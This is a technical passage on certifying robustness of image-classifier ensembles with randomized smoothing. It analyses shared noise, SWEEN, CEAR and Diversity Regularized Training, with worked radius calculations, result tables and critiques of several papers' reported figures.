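Making members smoother may also make them more alike. *LOTOS* (2024) found that lowering the Lipschitz constant makes each member harder to attack but makes an attack on one member more likely to work on the others. These results concern actual attacks. A certificate with a fixed constant wouldn't reflect the greater overlap, because it doesn't account for whether members are vulnerable in different directions.

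## What changes when random noise is applied to the whole ensemble?

The limits Petrov and colleagues derived apply when each member has its own smoothing or Lipschitz bound and the ensemble averages the results. A *smoothed ensemble* instead combines the members' outputs into one label for each noisy copy of the input, then returns the most frequent label.

Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any function that assigns a label to every input, so an ensemble can replace the single network without changing the proof. The members may vote, average their scores or follow the max-margin rule. Their weights may also vary with the input, which neither the counting rule nor the Lipschitz bound for averages allows. A cascade also qualifies, because this certificate doesn't rely on the members' own certificates.

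### Certifying a smoothed ensemble step by step

Horváth and colleagues use the standard procedure for a single network, with the ensemble in its place:

1. Draw 100 noisy copies of the input. Run every member on each copy, combine their outputs into one label, and take the most frequent label, A, as the candidate.
2. Draw 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often the ensemble returns A.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on p_A that is correct with a probability of at least 99.9%.
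4. If the bound is above one half, return A with a certified radius of sigma · Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

Step 2 needs new copies because a label may win the first round partly by luck. Counting the same copies again would make p_A look higher than it is.

Step 3 uses the Clopper-Pearson bound, which is the value of p_A at which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur only 0.1% of the time. If sigma is 0.5 and the ensemble returns A on 80,000 of the 100,000 copies, the bound is 0.796 and the certified radius is 0.414, compared with 0.421 if we knew that p_A was exactly 0.8. With 800 of 1,000 copies, the bound would be only 0.758 and the radius 0.35.

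Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. If the ensemble returns A on all 100,000 copies, the lower bound on A's probability is the number whose 100,000th power is 0.001, the permitted error rate. That number is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81 times sigma, or about 1.9 for sigma = 0.5. Certifying more than 3.81 times sigma requires more copies or a higher permitted error rate, however stable the ensemble is.

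Every member must receive the same noisy copy. If each of N members had its own noise, the ensemble's label would depend on N noisy inputs. An attacker who moves the original input by t moves all N of them by t, a total L2 shift of √N·t. The certified radius would therefore be √N times smaller for the same p_A. Suppose the members are three copies of one network that is right on 80% of noisy inputs. Separate noise makes their errors independent, so a majority is right 89.6% of the time. The formula gives a radius of 0.63 for that accuracy, but dividing by √3 leaves 0.36, which is less than the 0.42 of the network alone.

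Certifying three members separately requires three bounds, and their error probabilities add up. To keep the total at 0.1%, each bound may fail at most 0.033% of the time. This lowers the largest certifiable radius only slightly, from 1.91 to 1.89 at sigma = 0.5. The smoothed ensemble needs only one bound, however many members it has.

### Why the order of operations matters

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling*, introduced a method called SWEEN, which smooths a weighted average of networks. They point out that smoothing and averaging are interchangeable. If g_t(x) is member t's score averaged over the noise and w_t is its weight, the smoothed score of the ensemble is

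g(x) = w₁·g₁(x) + … + w_N·g_N(x).

It makes no difference whether we average over the members first or over the noise first, because both operations are sums.

Suppose each member gives a score of 1 to the label it returns and 0 to the others. Each member's smoothed score for A is then its own p_A, and the ensemble's is the weighted average of these values, which cannot exceed the largest of them.

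Choosing a label is not a sum, so choosing one on each noisy copy before averaging can change the score. Suppose three members classify five noisy copies of an input whose correct label is A, and each member is wrong on a different copy. Averaging all fifteen votes gives A a score of 0.8. But at least two members return A on every copy, so an ensemble that first picks a winner on each copy discards the minority votes and returns A all five times, for a score of 1.

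The smoothed ensemble can have a higher p_A than any of its members, even with two labels. In the two-label case, the average of the members' smoothed scores can't have a larger margin than the best member's.

Smoothing each member before the vote produces a different classifier from smoothing the whole ensemble, and the two may disagree on the label. Suppose three members return A on 55%, 55% and 10% of noisy copies of an input, with independent errors and only two labels. If we smooth each member and then take a hard vote, A wins by two to one. If we take the vote on each copy, A has a majority on only 35% of the copies, so the smoothed ensemble returns B.

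### Three members that are each right 80% of the time

The gain depends on how often the members are wrong on the same noisy copy. For example, with two labels and sigma = 0.5, three members that are each right on 80% of the copies each have a certified radius of 0.42. The table shows the radius of their smoothed hard vote for different patterns of error. Only the last row includes the small loss from sampling.

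| When the members are wrong | Copies on which at least two are wrong | p_A of the ensemble | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always exactly two at a time | 30% | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| All three on the same copies | 20% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Independently of each other | 10.4% | 0.896 | 0.63 |
| Never two on the same copy | 0% | 1 | 1.9 (the ceiling) |

In the first row, the three members make an average of 0.6 errors per noisy copy. These errors always occur in pairs, so two wrong members outvote the third on 30% of the copies.

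If we knew only that each member is right 80% of the time, we couldn't rule out the first row, so the provable radius would be 0.26. The sampling procedure runs all members on the same noisy copies and counts how often their combined label is A. This count includes the effect of any dependence between their errors, so we don't need to assume independence or estimate a correlation. Liang and Samavi (2021), in *Towards Robust Deep Learning With Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers*, proposed an early version of this certificate for a hard vote. They note that calculating p_A directly would require the joint distribution of the members' answers, which is hard to compute, so they estimate p_A by sampling.

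The first row also shows that a smoothed ensemble can have a smaller certified radius than a hard vote over separately smoothed members. The counting rule gives that vote a radius of 0.42 in every row.

The three linear classifiers from earlier fall between the last two rows. With sigma = 0.5 and boundaries at a distance of d = 0.42, each classifies 80% of the noisy copies correctly. Their boundaries face in different directions, so noise that pushes the input across one boundary usually moves it away from the other two. At least two members are wrong on 2.5% of the copies, compared with 10.4% if their errors were independent. The smoothed hard vote therefore has a p_A of 0.975 and a certified radius of 0.98. With score averaging, the ensemble returns A on every copy, so its radius is at the ceiling.

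The radius of 0.98 is larger than 2d = 0.84, the exact radius of the hard vote without noise. This is possible because smoothing changes the classifier. At a corner of the triangle, where the label of the original vote changes, B occupies only a narrow wedge. Far fewer than half of the noisy copies fall into that wedge, so the smoothed ensemble still returns A there.

### Members that are usually wrong

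Voting can also make an ensemble less accurate than its members. If independent members with two labels are each right on only 40% of the noisy copies, a majority of three is right on 35.2% of them, and a majority of five on 31.7%. Voting also increases the certified radius of the wrong label, which at sigma = 0.5 rises from 0.13 for one member to 0.19 for three. ACR doesn't reflect this increase, since both predictions are wrong.

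With more than two labels, an ensemble can certify inputs that none of its members can. Suppose each member returns A on 40% of the noisy copies and each of six other labels on 10%. No member can get a certificate, because p_A must exceed one half. But if the members' errors are independent, a large enough ensemble will return A on almost every copy, because A will usually get the most votes.

### How correlation limits the gain

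Horváth and colleagues explain the gain with a model of how much the score margin varies. They divide each member's scores at a given input into two parts. The clean part is the member's output without noise, which differs between members because training involves random choices. The noise part is the change in the scores that the noise causes. The model makes three assumptions:

- The noise part is zero on average. This is true if the scores are nearly linear around the input.
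- The clean part and the noise part are independent.
- The scores of two different members vary together in the same pattern as the scores of a single member, but more weakly. The covariance between members is ζ times the covariance within one member, where ζ lies between 0 and 1 and may differ for the two parts.

Averaging the scores of k members leaves the expected margin unchanged, while the variance of each part shrinks:

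ensemble's variance / one member's variance = (1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k.

The formula follows from adding up the margins. The variance of the sum contains k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, each ζ times as large as a variance. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average. This equals a single member's variance if the members respond identically (ζ = 1) and falls to 1/k of it if they are uncorrelated (ζ = 0). For values of ζ in between, it approaches ζ times a single member's variance as the ensemble grows.

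Suppose there are only two labels, which makes the effect on the radius easiest to see. After training, the clean part of the margin is fixed, and only the noise part varies between noisy copies. If the margin follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, it is positive with probability Φ(μ/s). The ensemble returns the expected label whenever the margin is positive, so the certified radius is sigma·μ/s, apart from the sampling loss. If all members have the same μ and s, averaging k of them multiplies the radius by √(k/(1 + ζ(k − 1))).

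| Correlation ζ of the noise parts | 3 members | 10 members | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 3.16 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| 0.8 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.12 |

For three uncorrelated members that are each right on 80% of the copies, this gives a radius of 0.42 × 1.73 = 0.73. The hard vote gave only 0.63 because it ignores how strongly each member prefers its label. The variance formula also accounts for the three linear classifiers, whose normals are 120 degrees apart. Any two of their scores have a correlation of −0.5, so with k = 3 the variance of the average is exactly zero. Trained networks are unlikely to behave like this, and the model covers only values of ζ from 0 to 1.

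The formula also predicts that the benefit levels off as members are added. Whatever the correlation, k members achieve a fraction 1 − 1/k of the largest possible reduction in variance, which is 67% for three members, 80% for five and 90% for ten.

Without assuming a normal distribution, Horváth and colleagues prove a weaker result. The probability of returning the expected label is at least 1 minus the sum, over all rival labels, of the margin's variance divided by the square of its mean. With one rival and a mean margin of two standard deviations, the bound is 0.75. Halving the variance raises it to 0.875. The result requires a positive mean margin over every rival, so it does not apply to inputs that the members usually get wrong.

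To test the assumptions, they trained 50 small networks that differed only in their random starting points and ran them on 100 images, with 1,000 noisy copies of each. The model fitted the scores very well at a noise level of 0.25. At 1.0, the scores were no longer close to linear over the range of the noise, so its average effect was often far from zero. Defining the clean part as the average score over the noisy copies removes this problem.

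In an example fitted to one image, with 1,000 noisy copies, replacing one network with an ensemble of 50 raised the expected certified radius by 191%. Drawing 50 times as many copies for the single network raised it by only 28%. Adding members helped more because it can increase p_A itself, while drawing more copies only tightens the estimate of p_A. The advantage of adding members is largest for inputs near the decision boundary. When p_A is close to 1, the number of copies limits the radius.

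The certificate doesn't depend on this model. If the correlations were higher than expected, the ensemble would return A less often and the count would give a smaller radius, which would still be valid.

### Measured gains

Horváth and colleagues tested ensembles of ten networks on CIFAR-10 and ensembles of three on ImageNet, using 500 test images from each dataset. Members of an ensemble usually had the same design and training method. In the table, "Noise" means training on noisy images, "Consistency" also rewards a network for giving similar answers on different noisy copies of an image, and "Adversarial" combines noise with adversarial training. The table compares ensembles with the best single member, which was chosen on separate images for CIFAR-10.

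| Test set and noise level | Training | One network, ACR | Ensemble, ACR | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | Noise | 0.450 | 0.541 | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.50 | Noise | 0.535 | 0.648 | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.00 | Noise | 0.532 | 0.607 | 14% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.50 | Consistency | 0.708 | 0.756 | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.50 | Adversarial | 0.707 | 0.730 | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.00 | Adversarial | 0.844 | 0.855 | 1% |
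| ImageNet, 1.00 | Consistency | 1.022 | 1.108 | 8% |

The paper's summary reports gains of 5% to 21% with 3 to 10 members. All nine comparisons with the larger CIFAR-10 networks show a gain, but three of the gains are below 5%.

The gains are much smaller for members with more advanced training. These members may respond to noise more similarly, which would mean a higher ζ. They may also have less room to improve on inputs whose radius is already near the ceiling. At a noise level of 0.5, where the ceiling is 1.9, a single network with adversarial training already certifies 23.4% of the images at a radius of 1.75, compared with 6.6% for a network trained only with noise. The ceiling is a less likely explanation at a noise level of 1.0, where it rises to 3.8.

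Certified accuracy also improved across a range of radii. For ten networks trained with a noise level of 0.5, it rose from 42.2% to 49.8% at a radius of 0.5, from 22.0% to 29.8% at 1.0, and from 6.6% to 9.6% at 1.75. Standard accuracy rose from 65.8% to 69.0%.

The effect of ensemble size closely matches the formula. For small networks trained at noise level 0.25, ACR was 0.434 for one network, 0.486 for three, 0.500 for five, 0.510 for ten and 0.517 for fifty. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks achieved 63%, 80% and 92% of the increase from one network to fifty. The match is only approximate evidence for the model, because ACR doesn't change in proportion to variance.

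The gains are too large to be explained by a lucky choice of members. Ten ensembles of five, formed by dividing up 50 small networks, had a mean ACR of 0.499 (standard deviation 0.0025), while the individual networks had a mean of 0.435 (standard deviation 0.0046). The difference is many times larger than the variation between training runs.

Combining members by hard vote kept most of the improvement over a single network that averaging their scores gave. At a noise level of 0.25, ten members trained with noise reached an average certified radius (ACR) of 0.529 by voting and 0.541 by averaging, compared with 0.450 for one network. With consistency training, voting reached 0.574 and averaging 0.583, compared with 0.546 for one network. In both cases, fitting a separate weight for each member gave slightly worse results than equal weights.

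The members don't need to be entirely separate networks. In one experiment, the team placed four different noise-removing networks in front of the same classifier. Combining their outputs raised ACR to 0.445, from 0.378 with the best single noise-removing network, but lowered standard accuracy from 76.4% to 75.2%. The approach also works with other kinds of noise. For certificates that measure the radius in changed pixels, an ensemble of three raised the average radius on ImageNet from 2.34 to 2.99 pixels.

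Weak members can still lower an ensemble's accuracy at some radii. On ImageNet, one group of three networks with different adversarial training had standard accuracies of 40.6%, 39.4% and 32.0%. Their ensemble reached 38.6%, less than its best member, although its ACR was higher (1.065 compared with 1.011).

### Does SWEEN certify individual inputs?

Liu and colleagues report similar gains. On CIFAR-10, they combined eight networks of the same design, trained with noise. At a noise level of 0.5, the best member had an ACR of 0.581 and the ensemble had 0.691, a gain of 19%. At noise levels of 0.25 and 1.0, the gains were 15% and 10%. An ensemble of six networks of different sizes gained 18% at a noise level of 0.5. On ImageNet, combining three networks raised ACR from 0.727 to 0.816 at the same noise level.

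Here too, ensembling helped less when the members were better trained. When the six members were trained with the method of Zhai and colleagues, which optimizes networks directly for a large certified radius, the gain at a noise level of 0.5 was 7%. Combining the three smallest of these networks at a noise level of 1.0 raised ACR only from 0.793 to 0.796, and the best member had slightly higher certified accuracy than the ensemble at several radii.

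SWEEN freezes the trained members and fits only the weights that combine them, by minimizing the ensemble's classification loss on noisy images. Its gains are close to those Horváth and colleagues achieved with equal weights, so fitting the weights probably adds little when the members are similar.

Horváth and colleagues chose not to compare their results with SWEEN's. They object that Liu and colleagues neither correct for multiple statistical tests nor account for sampling uncertainty. In their view, SWEEN's results therefore describe robustness over a whole distribution of inputs and don't certify each input with high confidence.

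One theoretical result for SWEEN shows that, with enough randomly drawn candidate networks, some choice of weights brings the ensemble's average certified radius (ACR) close to that of the best possible mixture of such networks. The guarantee concerns an average over all inputs, and halving the permitted gap can require 16 times as many members. It doesn't show that the best mixture is much more robust than a single network. The theory covers averages of smoothed scores, which are the same whether smoothing or averaging comes first.

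The objection doesn't apply to SWEEN's experiments. Liu and colleagues certified the ensembles with the algorithm of Cohen and colleagues, using 100,000 noisy copies and a failure probability of 0.1%. The reported 600,600 network evaluations per image are consistent with this, since they equal 100,100 noisy copies for each of six members. The algorithm treats the ensemble as one classifier and computes one lower bound per image, so it needs no correction for multiple tests. It gives an individual certificate of the same kind that Horváth and colleagues issue.

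Estimating each member's smoothed scores separately and then combining the estimates would require a correction. SWEEN's formula for swapping the order of smoothing and averaging may suggest this procedure, but the experiments don't use it. In them, the ensemble chooses a label for each noisy copy of the input, which is also why the formula doesn't limit the gains.

### What CEAR certifies

*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) combines several defences in an ensemble of five networks. A teacher network first produces confidences for the training images, and the members learn to reproduce those confidences on noisy versions of the same images. In the full version, each member also trains with a different amount of noise to make the members less alike.

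CEAR can combine the members' confidences in two ways. The first is a weighted average, giving more weight to members with higher certified accuracy on a validation set. The second is the *geometric median*, the list of confidences with the smallest total distance to the members' lists. A few extreme outputs affect this median less than they affect an average. Both rules assign one label to each noisy copy, so the theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies to both.

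The certification algorithm gives each noisy copy of the input to all members, combines their outputs and counts the resulting labels. The proof covers only this smoothed ensemble, but the stated result attributes the radius to the ensemble without smoothing.

For everyday use, CEAR describes a different system, which adds separate noise to each member's input, runs each member once and returns the combined label. Its answer is random, so the same input can get different labels. Even with shared noise, a single run of an ensemble with a p_A of 0.8 returns a label other than A one time in five. The certificate guarantees only that A remains the most frequent label over many runs.

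Liang and Samavi define their classifier as a single noisy run of the ensemble, then state that its answer stays constant within the radius. Their proof, like CEAR's, supports this only for the most frequent answer across noisy runs.

Repeating CEAR's noisy run and counting the answers would not justify the published radii. Because the five members receive separate noise, the formula's radius must be divided by √5. The noise level in everyday use is also only 0.03 for CIFAR-10, according to the paper, while the certificates use 0.25 to 1.0. With the lower noise level and the division by √5, the largest radius that 100,000 runs could certify at 99.9% confidence would be about 0.05.

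Sadig and colleagues report higher certified accuracy for their smoothed ensemble than for two baselines, a single smoothed network and their own version of SWEEN. On CIFAR-10 with a noise level of 0.25, combining members by geometric median, without varied training noise, reached 51% at a radius of 0.5, against 46% for SWEEN and 37% for the single network. On MNIST with a noise level of 1.0, the weighted average reached 20% at a radius of 2.0, against 9% for SWEEN and 5% for the single network. The weighted average tended to do best at larger radii, and the median at smaller ones.

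These comparisons don't isolate the effect of combining members, because CEAR also changes how the members are trained. The baselines are weak too. The table compares certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a noise level of 1.0 across three papers that use the same network design but may not use the same test images.

| Classifier | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
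| Liu and colleagues, average single network | 37.8% | 24.7% | 13.5% | 7.1% |
| Liu and colleagues, eight networks | 41.0% | 27.6% | 16.7% | 9.2% |
| Horváth and colleagues, one network | 34.4% | 22.0% | 13.8% | 9.0% |
| Horváth and colleagues, ten networks | 37.6% | 24.8% | 16.4% | 11.2% |
| Sadig and colleagues, one network | 23% | 11% | 6% | 1% |
| Sadig and colleagues, their version of SWEEN | 26% | 16% | 9% | 4% |
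| Sadig and colleagues, CEAR with weighted average | 30% | 20% | 15% | 8% |

CEAR clearly beats its own baselines, but it scores lower than a single network from either of the older papers at radii of 0.5 and 1.0, and about the same at 1.5 and 2.0. Much of its reported advantage may therefore come from weak baseline networks.

Two of the reported figures also look wrong. With a noise level of 0.5, CEAR's weighted average certifies 5% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 2.0, which is above the ceiling of 1.9 for 100,000 copies at 99.9% confidence. The paper doesn't state how many copies it used, and about 220,000 would make the radius possible at that confidence. But the same method certifies 43% of the much easier MNIST images at 1.75 and none at 2.0, which suggests that the ceiling lies between those radii. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the single network's certified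 accuracy rises from 7% at a radius of 0.4 to 9% at 0.5, which is impossible if both figures describe the same classifier and images.

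## Do members with different gradients give larger radii, and can training produce them?

Ensemble members usually differ by chance, because they start training with different random weights. Yang and colleagues asked which differences between members enlarge the certified radius, and whether training can produce them on purpose. They proved a theorem relating the radius to the members' gradients, then derived two training losses from it.

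### Theorem 1, term by term

The theorem covers score averaging with fixed weights. Take one rival label, and let each member's margin be its score for the correct label minus its score for that rival. If the weights add up to one, two numbers describe the ensemble at the input:

- M, the weighted average of the members' margins
- G, the L2 length of the weighted average of the margins' gradients.

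G is small if the members' gradients are short, or if they point in different directions and partly cancel.

Gradients describe the slopes only at the input itself, so the theorem also assumes a limit on how quickly the gradients change. A score is *β-smooth* if moving the input by an L2 distance t changes the score's gradient by at most β·t. If β is zero, the score is linear.

The theorem consists of two inequalities. The ensemble keeps its label everywhere within distance r if, for every rival,

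G ≤ M/r − βr.

Conversely, if the ensemble keeps its label within r, then for every rival

G ≤ M/r + βr.

Multiplying by r makes the terms easier to interpret. If the slope stayed constant, moving a distance r in the worst direction would lower the margin by r·G. Curvature can raise or lower this loss by up to β·r². The first inequality holds when the margin is large enough to cover the loss even if curvature adds β·r² to it, and the second fails when the margin is too small even if curvature subtracts β·r².

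Suppose two equally weighted members have a margin of 0.6 each over a single rival, and their margins have the gradients (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6). Each gradient has length 1, but their average is (0, 0.6), with length 0.6. Solving the two inequalities for r gives these limits on the robust radius:

| β | Each member | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | exactly 0.60 | exactly 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 to 0.64 | 0.87 to 1.27 |
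| 0.2 | 0.54 to 0.70 | at least 0.79 |
| 1 | at least 0.42 | at least 0.53 |

At β = 0.2 the ensemble is still provably better than its members. At β = 1 the second inequality always holds, so there are no upper limits and we can't tell whether the ensemble is better.

The theorem's sufficient and necessary conditions are different inequalities. They differ by 2βr, so they coincide only when β is zero. Neither requires diverse gradients, because identical members with short gradients also have a small G. Yang and colleagues therefore overstate the theorem when they call diverse gradients and large margins the "sufficient and necessary" conditions for a robust ensemble.

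In the three-line example, β is zero, the average margin is d and the three gradients cancel completely. The first inequality then holds for every r, which agrees with the unlimited radius of score averaging.

### When does an ensemble beat its members?

A corollary compares two members with their weighted average. Suppose that both members keep the correct label within r, that the average is correct at the input, and that for every rival the angle between the two gradients is at least θ. The ensemble then keeps its label within

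R = r · (1 − Δ)/(1 + Δ) / √(1 − C·(1 − cos θ)).

C depends on how evenly the two members contribute, and is largest, at one half, when weight times margin is the same for both. Δ is a number from 0 up to 1 that allows for curvature. β may be at most Δ times the smaller member margin, divided by the square of the larger of r and R. The table gives R/r for members that contribute equally.

| Angle between the gradients | Δ = 0 (linear) | Δ = 0.1 |
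|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 60° | 1.15 | 0.94 |
| 90° | 1.41 | 1.16 |
| 120° | 2.00 | 1.64 |

A value below 1 means only that the corollary proves no gain. With Δ = 0.1, it proves a gain only if the gradients are at least 70 degrees apart. In the linear column, R equals r/cos(θ/2), the distance from the input to the point where the two straight boundaries meet.

The corollary compares the ensemble's radius with one that both members reach, which is at most the smaller of their two radii. Suppose two linear members have equal margins, perpendicular gradients and radii of 2 and 0.5. Their average has a radius of 0.97, almost double the weaker member's but less than half the stronger one's. The paper's claim that an ensemble can always be more robust than a single member "under mild conditions" therefore holds against the weaker member, but against the stronger one only if their radii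 are similar.

For larger ensembles, a further proposition shows that if two groups of members each satisfy the first inequality at r, and the groups' combined gradients point in different directions, then merging the groups gives a certified radius above r, though the proof doesn't establish by how much.

### Averaging compared with the max-margin rule

For the max-margin rule, which follows the member with the largest margin, Yang and colleagues prove similar inequalities, but only for two members. The sum of the two gradients must be small for every pair of rivals, one for each member, whereas equal-weight averaging requires this only when the rival is the same for both members. With two members, the theorem therefore never certifies a larger radius for max-margin than for averaging. If there are also only two labels, the two rules always agree, because the member with the larger margin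 also determines the average's prediction.

For larger ensembles, the paper compares lower bounds on the probability of a correct answer under noise. The max-margin rule has the higher bound when the members favour the same wrong label, but averaging has the higher bound when their errors go to different labels, because it dilutes each error. When the members' confidences in the correct label follow a uniform distribution, max-margin always has the higher bound once the ensemble is large enough.

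These results assume that the members' confidences vary independently under noise, but real members receive the same noisy copy of the input, so their confidences are not independent. The result for large ensembles also relies on the sharp edges of the uniform distribution. The max-margin bound depends on the highest and lowest confidences, which settle quickly as members are added because of those edges. Under a bell curve, they would settle far more slowly than the average, so averaging would give the larger radius.

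On 1,000 test images, the paper's criterion predicted which rule had the larger radius with a score of 0.66, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The choice of rule hardly matters for the trained ensembles of three, because the two rules' certified accuracies never differ by more than one percentage point in the main results.

The paper also analyses a selection rule for members that have been smoothed individually. The ensemble uses the label of the smoothed member with the highest top-class probability, and its certified radius is the midpoint between the largest and the smallest member radius. Members with radii of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 that agree on the label give the ensemble a radius of 0.55, slightly more than the median of 0.5 from counting certificates. After the input moves a distance t, the strongest member still has a radius of at least 0.9 − t, while a member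 that has switched to a wrong label has a radius of at most t − 0.2. The first is larger as long as t is below 0.55, so the ensemble does not select a member with a wrong label. If the member with radius 0.2 returns a wrong label from the start, its radius counts as −0.2 and the ensemble's radius falls to 0.35.

Yang and colleagues prefer to smooth the whole ensemble. For two members under the max-margin rule, they show that this gives a larger radius than smoothing the members first if the rule picks the correct member more than about two thirds of the time on noisy copies where only one is right. If it picks correctly at most half of the time, smoothing the members first is at least as good.

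### How far does the theorem reach?

Ordinary networks have a very large β, so the first inequality certifies almost nothing for them. Smoothing makes β manageable. Yang and colleagues prove that averaging a confidence over Gaussian noise makes it β-smooth with

β = 2/sigma².

The second derivative of the smoothed confidence in any direction is the average, over the noise, of the original confidence times (z² − 1)/sigma², where z is a standard normal variable. Since confidences lie between 0 and 1 and z² averages 1, the absolute value of this derivative is at most (1 + 1)/sigma² = 2/sigma².

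This value of β puts a ceiling on the radius. G cannot be negative, so the first inequality requires M/r ≥ 2r/sigma², or r ≤ sigma·√(M/2). A margin between confidences is at most 1, which leaves

r ≤ sigma/√2, or about 0.71 times sigma.

Even members whose gradients cancel perfectly cannot exceed this ceiling, which is 0.35 at sigma = 0.5, while the paper's best-known results are for a radius of 1.5. A sharper curvature bound would not close the gap. In the paper's example of a smoothed score, the bound β cannot be below 0.24/sigma², and even that value would cap the radius at about twice sigma. The randomized smoothing certificate, by contrast, reaches 3.81 times sigma with the usual 100,000 noisy copies.

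The corollary has a still shorter reach. With Δ = 0.1, the enlarged radius R can be at most 0.22 times sigma.

The second inequality is no more informative. The slope of a smoothed margin is at most about 0.8/sigma, so with β = 2/sigma² the inequality can fail only if the margin is below 0.08. It therefore excludes no radius for inputs with larger margins.

Applying the theorem directly would also require a lot of computation, because the number of noisy copies needed to estimate a smoothed gradient grows with the number of input coordinates. Yang and colleagues therefore use the theorem only to motivate the training, and certify the smoothed ensemble with the same sampling procedure as Horváth and colleagues. The reported radii are sound whether or not the theorem applies.

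Even this motivation relies on an approximation, because the theorem is about the members' average confidence under noise, while the certificate depends on how often the ensemble returns a label. The paper treats the two as nearly equal. The approximation is poor on noisy copies where one member is wrong and the others outvote it, and these are the copies on which a smoothed ensemble improves on its members.

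### Diversity Regularized Training

Diversity Regularized Training (DRT) adds two losses to the members' ordinary training. For each noisy training image, it uses every pair of members that both label the image correctly. Let mᵢ and mⱼ be the two members' margins, each measured against that member's own runner-up class.

- The *gradient-diversity loss* is the length of the sum of the gradients of mᵢ and mⱼ. It falls when the gradients point in opposite directions and when they become shorter.
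- The *confidence-margin loss* is −(mᵢ + mⱼ), which falls as the margins grow.

Two weights, ρ₁ and ρ₂, scale these losses relative to the ordinary one. A pair of members contributes nothing to these losses if either member is wrong, so the ordinary loss first has to make the members accurate.

Summing the gradients of all members at once would follow the theorem more closely. Yang and colleagues rejected this design because the sum is meaningful only if all members have the same runner-up, which is less common than two members sharing one. But DRT doesn't require the two members of a pair to share a runner-up either. When their runners-up differ, the loss corresponds to the condition for the max-margin rule, not the one for averaging.

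Because the loss is computed over pairs of gradients, a lower loss can come with a smaller radius. If three gradients of length 1 are 120 degrees apart, they sum to zero, but each pair has a sum of length 1, so the total loss is 3. If two are identical and the third is opposite, the pairs' sums have lengths 2, 0 and 0, so the total loss is 2. Switching from the first arrangement to the second would lower the loss but reduce the radius of score averaging in the three-line example from unlimited to 3d.

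With three members, all the pair sums can be zero only if every gradient is zero, so the loss also pushes each member's gradient to shrink. Yang and colleagues intended this balance between direction and length, arguing that penalizing length alone would hurt accuracy.

### Results with three members

Yang and colleagues trained three members in the ordinary way and then with DRT for another 150 passes through the data on CIFAR-10. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for equal-weight averaging at a noise level of 0.5. "Light" and "heavy" refer to the weight of the gradient-diversity loss.

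| Members at noise level 0.5 | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training, one network | 68.2% | 44.9% | 23.1% | 10.0% |
| Noise training, average of three | 69.4% | 47.5% | 29.2% | 13.3% |
| The same with light DRT | 69.7% | 50.8% | 30.8% | 15.9% |
| The same with heavy DRT | 51.2% | 42.4% | 33.6% | 24.9% |
| Adversarial training, one network | 60.6% | 47.9% | 34.8% | 21.9% |
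| Adversarial training, average of three | 61.1% | 48.8% | 36.2% | 24.2% |
| The same with light DRT | 61.9% | 50.2% | 37.9% | 25.0% |
| The same with heavy DRT | 56.4% | 48.2% | 39.5% | 30.3% |

At a radius of 1.5, adversarially trained members have a certified accuracy of 21.9% singly, 24.2% when averaged and 30.3% as an ensemble trained with DRT. But the DRT ensemble labels only 56.4% of the images correctly at radius zero, compared with 61.1% for the average without DRT. For members trained with noise, heavy DRT lowers standard accuracy by 18 points. Light DRT doesn't lower it, but improves certified accuracy much less at large radii.

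The paper's main table doesn't show this trade-off because it reports the best ensemble for each radius separately. The 72.6% at radius zero and the 30.3% at radius 1.5 are in the same row but come from different ensembles with different noise levels.

The main table shows the trade-off on ImageNet, because Yang and colleagues chose large loss weights to do well at large radii.

| Members on ImageNet | Radius 0 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
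|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training, one network | 57.2% | 37.0% | 19.6% | 12.4% |
| Noise training, average of three | 58.2% | 38.6% | 21.6% | 14.4% |
| The same with DRT | 52.2% | 41.8% | 24.2% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial training, one network | 54.6% | 43.8% | 27.0% | 20.4% |
| Adversarial training, average of three | 55.2% | 44.4% | 28.2% | 22.0% |
| The same with DRT | 49.8% | 44.4% | 30.4% | 23.2% |

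The largest gains are on MNIST. At a radius of 2.5, certified accuracy is 11.5% for one network trained with noise, 12.9% for the average of three such networks, and 29.0% with DRT.

DRT also raises the average certified radius (ACR). For members trained with noise on CIFAR-10, at a noise level of 1.0, the ACR is 0.559 for one network, 0.579 for the averaged ensemble and 0.744 with DRT. For adversarially trained members at the same noise level, the reported ACR falls from 0.730 for one network to 0.689 for an average of three. One of these two figures looks wrong, because the averaged ensemble has higher certified accuracy than the single network at every listed radius up to 2.0.

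### Do two-point gains exceed sampling error?

The tests used 1,000 images each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 500 for ImageNet. The increase from 21.9% to 24.2% is therefore 23 more images out of 1,000. If the two classifiers had been tested on separate random samples of 1,000 images, the 95% margin of error for the difference between them would be 3.7 points. A two-point gain falls within that margin, while the 6.1 points that DRT adds exceed it.

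Both classifiers were tested on the same images, which makes the comparison more precise. The 2.3-point gain would be statistically significant if the average had gained or lost certification on fewer than about 140 images in total, but the paper doesn't report that number. Horváth and colleagues found that averaging gives gains many times larger than the variation between training runs, so the small gain here is probably real, though the paper's own figures don't establish it.

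With 500 images, the margin of error for the difference between two accuracies measured on separate samples is about 6 points. The 5-point loss at radius zero on ImageNet, from 57.2% to 52.2%, is within that margin, although adversarially trained members show a similar loss. The gains that DRT adds to adversarially trained members on ImageNet are also within the margin, since none exceeds 2.8 points, or 14 images.

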